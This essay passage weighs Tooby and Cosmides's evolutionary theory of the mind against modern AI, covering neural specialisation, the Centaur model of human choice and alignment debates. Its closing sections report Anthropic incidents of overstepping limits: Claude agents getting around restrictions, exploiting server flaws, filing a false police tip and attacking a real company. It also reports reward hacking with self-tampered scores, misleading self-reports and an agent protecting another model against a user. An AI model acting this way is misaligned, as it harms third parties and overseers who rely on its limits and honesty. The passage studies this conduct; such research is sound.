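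In a second round of laboratory tests, the models redesigned the parts of antibody fragments that bind to a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. But the general models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and OpenAI warned that some benchmark scores might partly reflect memorised answers. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 also scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the task in the second row, where the internal model did best.

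These results allow for a modest version of the mosaic, since the first experiment connected a general model to specialised ones. But the general model did the central design work and the specialised ones assisted it, which is the reverse of what Tooby proposed. His 2009 forecast that an all-purpose AI would remain elusive had no date, and people can still argue about whether a model with uneven abilities counts as all-purpose. However, his reason for the forecast, that general methods lead nowhere near human intelligence, was wrong.

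His argument probably failed because some of its premises hold for brains but not for computers. Our ancestors' brains had to fit in a skull and run on the energy from their food, so shortcuts that saved computation were valuable. Sutton argues that AI researchers can instead wait a few years and use far more computation. Tooby and Cosmides also stressed facts that nobody could learn in one lifetime, such as which plants harm an embryo. But a model trained on the writings of millions of people, including doctors who compared thousands of pregnancies, isn't limited to one lifetime of experience.

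### Specialised parts inside general models

Tooby's claim that a broadly competent system contains specialised parts has held up better. A general training method can produce such parts, just as natural selection produced eyes, livers and the program for recognising siblings by following one simple rule. The iron law applies to finished programs, so it does not rule out a single learning procedure that builds many of them.

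One sign of specialisation in people is that damage can remove one ability and spare another. A stroke, for example, may destroy someone's ability to speak grammatically but leave their spatial reasoning intact. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), by Katharina Dobs and colleagues, looked for the same pattern in an artificial network trained both to recognise faces and to classify objects. When the researchers disabled the units that mattered most for faces, face recognition suffered much more than object recognition. Disabling the units that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect. The network had largely separated the two tasks without being designed to.

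Mixture-of-experts models are divided by design. Each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Training determines what each expert does. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral AI examined a model that used two of eight experts at each layer. They found no obvious division by topic, and biology and philosophy papers went to much the same experts. But the router responded to features of syntax, such as the indentation in computer code.

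So networks do develop specialised parts, but the parts need not match the categories a psychologist or an engineer would choose. Mixture-of-experts models also show how training can handle the engineering problems Tooby raised in 2015. The router selects which experts to activate, and the experts exchange information in a shared numerical format. Training adjusts the router and experts together according to the performance of the whole model, so engineers did not have to work out half a million possible conflicts by hand.

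### Copying the human mind

The case for copying parts from a map of the human mind is weaker. Dobs and colleagues did not give their network a model of the human face-recognition system, and it still developed a separate system for faces. Protein design is an even clearer example. None of our ancestors had to design a protein, so engineers have no evolved program for it to copy. Tooby's own remarks about inventing programs unknown in nature also support this conclusion. A map of the mind might still have given researchers useful ideas, but they built broadly competent systems without one.

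Tooby's side can reply that today's models depend on evolved minds in another way, because they learn from text those minds produced. A model can learn from this text that a baby your mother nurses is your sibling, that solid objects do not pass through each other, and that people get angry when friends treat them badly. People noticed these things with the help of their evolved programs, so the success of language models does not show that a general method could have become as competent from scratch. The approximation of AIXI did start from scratch, and it managed only small games.

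This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the human mind is a blank slate, but it does little to support the mosaic proposal. If a model can learn the results of evolved programs from text, engineers have less need to map those programs and rebuild them one at a time.

The other reply is that the models' abilities remain uneven, as the iron law predicts. GPT-6.2 predicts well how a small molecule attaches to a protein, yet OpenAI's models struggle to work out a protein's whole structure from its sequence. But unevenness alone is weak evidence for the law, since any learner does better where it has more practice or better data. Under the law, intelligence about one thing causes stupidity about others, so its supporters would need to show that a model got worse at some tasks because it had improved at others.

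## Whether an AI needs a map of human motives to respect human values

The abstract of the 2010 talk is mostly about making machines more capable, but it also briefly addresses human values. Tooby and Cosmides wrote that an AI can communicate with people or respect their values only if it has "accurate models" of the programs people use to represent the world and the programs that motivate them.

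In a 2009 version of this sentence, Tooby wrote only that an AI would need such models to understand "what we mean by a question or want by a request". He and Cosmides may have added the part about values for their hosts at the Singularity Institute, which had been working on the question for about a decade under the name "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) carried an endorsement from Goertzel, who later sat on the summit panel with Tooby. "Alignment", now the usual word for the subject, caught on a few years after the summit.

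### Understanding, predicting and caring

Suppose a man leaves $300,000 to his daughter Ana, his son Ben and his stepson Carl, and asks them to divide it fairly. Ana, the executor, asks an AI assistant to propose a division.

The assistant has to understand the request. "Fairly" might mean equal shares, or more for whoever is poorest or whoever nursed the father in his last years. The assistant also has to predict what the three heirs value, including things nobody has mentioned. Carl, for example, may see a smaller share as proof that he was never really family. And it has to act on what it has learned, proposing a fair division even if an unfair one would please Ana more.

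Tooby and Cosmides's sentence covers understanding and prediction. It makes accurate models necessary for respecting people's values but doesn't imply that such models are enough. A con artist may know what his victims care about as well as their friends do and use that knowledge to rob them.

Accurate models may not be necessary. The assistant could ask all three heirs what they want and leave the decision to them, which requires much less knowledge of psychology. It would still need some, since Carl might say he is happy with less just to avoid a quarrel.

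### Why a simple rule would miss something

If values come from many evolved programs, as Tooby thought, no simple rule is likely to capture them. Equal shares don't account for the years Ben spent nursing his father. Payment for care doesn't account for Carl's debts, and division by genetic relatedness leaves Carl with nothing. Ana's feelings may depend on her kinship index for each brother, how each has treated her, and whether she is angry with either.

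Tooby wanted to map the "circuit logic" of each program behind such feelings. His 2009 list included guilt, anger, status and political identification. In the long term, he wanted a model of human nature as precise as the engineering specifications for a robot's control systems.

Yudkowsky agreed that human values have many parts, and thought that leaving out even one could be disastrous. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagined a powerful mind with almost every human value but no sense of boredom. It might fill the future with repetitions of a single excellent experience.

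But a complete map would also include motives that few people would want an AI to serve. Tooby blamed evolved programs for war and oppression, and he hoped that people who understood them could "awaken" from the roles these programs assign. The assistant might use a map to predict correctly that Ana will care less about Carl than about Ben, but it could not use the map to decide whether to go along with that, especially if Ana also believes that stepchildren should count equally.

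### Learning what people value without a map

A language model can learn a good deal about inheritance quarrels from novels, court judgments and advice columns without first being given a theory of the evolved mind. It can also learn from records of what people do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tests how far learning from such records can go.

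The researchers built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, on a dataset they called Psych-101. The dataset contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, written out as text. The researchers left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of added numbers, equal to 0.15% of its size. Training took about five days on one processor.

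The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models psychologists designed for particular kinds of task. Each score is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower is better, and guessing at random between two options would score 0.69. Scores in different rows are not comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
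|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with an unfamiliar number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The scores in the first row mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also predicted behaviour well in moral decisions and economic games that were not in its training data.

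These results show that a model can predict many human choices without a map of evolved programs, but they show less about values. Psych-101 is mainly about learning and decision-making, and Binz and colleagues still want to add more social psychology. The participants came largely from rich Western countries, and the data contain little about them as individuals. A dispute between Ana, Ben and Carl would depend on their relationships, culture and personal history, which the data cover less well.

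Critics have also questioned what Centaur learned. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that hidden regularities in the dataset may contribute to Centaur's apparent success. For example, if people in some experiment tend to repeat their last choice, a model could predict their choices fairly well without representing their reasons. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) credits Centaur with bringing data from many experiments into one format, but addresses what its subtitle calls "the Limits of Prediction as Explanation in Cognitive Science".

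That distinction matters more to a psychologist than to Ana's assistant, which could do its job with good predictions alone. But explanations help when a case is unlike earlier ones. A will may look the same whether Carl joined the family at age two or at fourteen. The theory of kin detection predicts different family feelings in the two cases, which gives the assistant a reason to ask how old he was.

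Prediction can also help researchers find explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. Binz and colleagues asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices, and it suggested that people counted positive ratings and used the best expert only to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not. In these cases, people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed both considerations predicted the choices as well as Centaur did, and a person could still understand it. Tooby expected machines to gain their understanding of people from a map of the mind, but here a model that could already predict people's choices helped researchers work out a small part of that map.

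### Knowing values and caring about them

Yudkowsky's main worry is that a powerful AI would not share human values, whether or not it could learn them. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn them as it learns chemistry, because facts about people are useful for almost any goal. But knowing those facts would not make it adopt the values. If its goals differed from ours and it became too powerful to stop, understanding us would only make it more effective at pursuing them.

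Tooby and Cosmides's theory may explain why they move so easily from accurate models to respect in their sentence. In *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett argue that the conceptual and motivational functions of the human mind evolved to be intertwined. Kin detection fits this claim, since the mechanism that identifies someone as a brother also makes a person more willing to help him. An AI that learns the word "brother" from text acquires the concept without that mechanism. The more closely evolution tied concepts to motives in people, the less we can assume that a machine with the concepts will also have the motives.

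A defender of current methods can reply that developers teach a model facts and also train it to behave well. This training can build on a detailed concept of fairness that the model already has. The accuracy of that concept does not determine whether the training succeeds.

### Building social instincts into a machine

The present-day work closest to Tooby's programme is by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety. His essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex, acquires its knowledge during a person's life. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists largely of inborn circuits that reward some thoughts and actions and punish others. Byrnes wants to find the circuits behind compassion and other social instincts so that engineers could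 build similar rewards into an AI that learns as the brain does. They might leave out less welcome instincts, such as envy.

Tooby would use his map to improve an AI's model of people, so that Ana's assistant could predict that Carl will be hurt. Byrnes would use his to shape the AI's own motives, so that the assistant would mind hurting Carl. Byrnes also needs a smaller map, because he thinks people learn most of the specialised knowledge that Tooby attributed to evolved programs.

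Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, doubts that genes can specify human values directly. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he accepts that genes can wire up simple reactions, such as a liking for sweet tastes. But people learn concepts like "my brother" or "a fair share", and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent them, so there is no obvious way for genes to attach desires to them. Turner concludes that human values must mostly develop from simple inborn rewards and learning over a lifetime.

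This is a serious problem for any theory in which evolution wrote detailed values into the brain, but less so for kin detection. Evolution did not have to locate the concept of a brother if a cruder signal was enough, such as the number of years a familiar child has been around. The findings on adopted siblings and stepsiblings fit this, because years together predicted altruism even among people who knew they were not genetic siblings. Byrnes answers Turner similarly, suggesting that inborn detectors for features such as faces and voices train other circuits during life, which then come to respond to much richer ideas about people.

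Turner's argument therefore rules out less than its title suggests. It makes a finished map of values less likely, since much of what Ana means by "fair" would depend on her upbringing. Byrnes calls his account of the circuits a sketch, and engineers can't copy the circuits until someone has traced them.

### Tooby on machines with desires

Tooby would probably have disliked the idea of giving an AI social instincts. In 2015, he called animals like us "motivated intelligences capable of taking action" and thought it fortunate that AIs were not like this. In his view, they were at most "trivially motivated", did not connect their goals to a comprehensive picture of the world, and could do only a few things, such as run a refinery or switch a furnace on and off. He thought people who feared AIs were projecting "primate dominance dramas" onto machines.

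Engineers could change this by giving AIs desires and the power to act on them, but Tooby thought that "would be insane", because people already struggle with one another's conflicting demands. He foresaw danger from humans. He wrote that some people's evolved programs for dominance had been triggered, and that these people were acquiring ever more powerful tools, including computers, for winning conflicts by destruction.

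His description suited the refinery controllers of 2015, but it does not fit the agents of 2026, which are general models with broad knowledge of the world that can browse websites, fill in forms and run code. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude, one of these agents, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

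Anthropic described most of this conduct as "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An assistant that behaved this way might understand that Ana wants the estate settled by Friday and still not respect the limits her bank had set. If the bank allowed it only to view the accounts, it might look for another way to move the money.

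Other cases may come from poor understanding. In July 2026 a smaller Claude model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. It may have failed to predict how such a tip would affect detectives or a grieving family.

Two of the incidents that Anthropic examined in September 2026 show how researchers can begin to separate these explanations. Both happened during cybersecurity exercises that were meant to run offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so it responded to information about what people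 would permit.

Claude Mythos 5 responded less than Opus 4.7 when researchers made it clearer that the systems it was attacking were real. It became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A better model of human motives might have helped Opus 4.7, but it is less clear how it would have helped Mythos 5, which could already describe the harm.

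Tooby was right to the extent that these incidents involved no primate struggle for dominance. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, but the models still did harm by pursuing an ordinary task too single-mindedly.

Tooby also wrote as though AIs would acquire desires only if engineers chose to supply them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that casts doubt on this. Researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which it could earn a high score by cheating. It became strongly motivated to score well, and in simulations it attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own scoring. Before this training, the model misbehaved less. The researchers chose the flawed tasks deliberately, but took them from the company's real training work, where such flaws had arisen by accident.

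Calling a model "motivated" describes what it did, and the same behavior can have several explanations. An agent that gets around a restriction might be trying to help its user or earn a high score, or it might wrongly assume it has permission. Asking the agent does not reliably show which explanation is right. Anthropic at first concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as the models had said, but it later regretted relying on their account.

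Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include agents that went against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model, which looks less like excessive devotion to a task. *Why did my model do that*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes attempts to find the motives behind such behaviour in test cases where several were plausible. A related article, *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, predicts that this will get harder, because a more capable model's suspicious actions will have more possible explanations.
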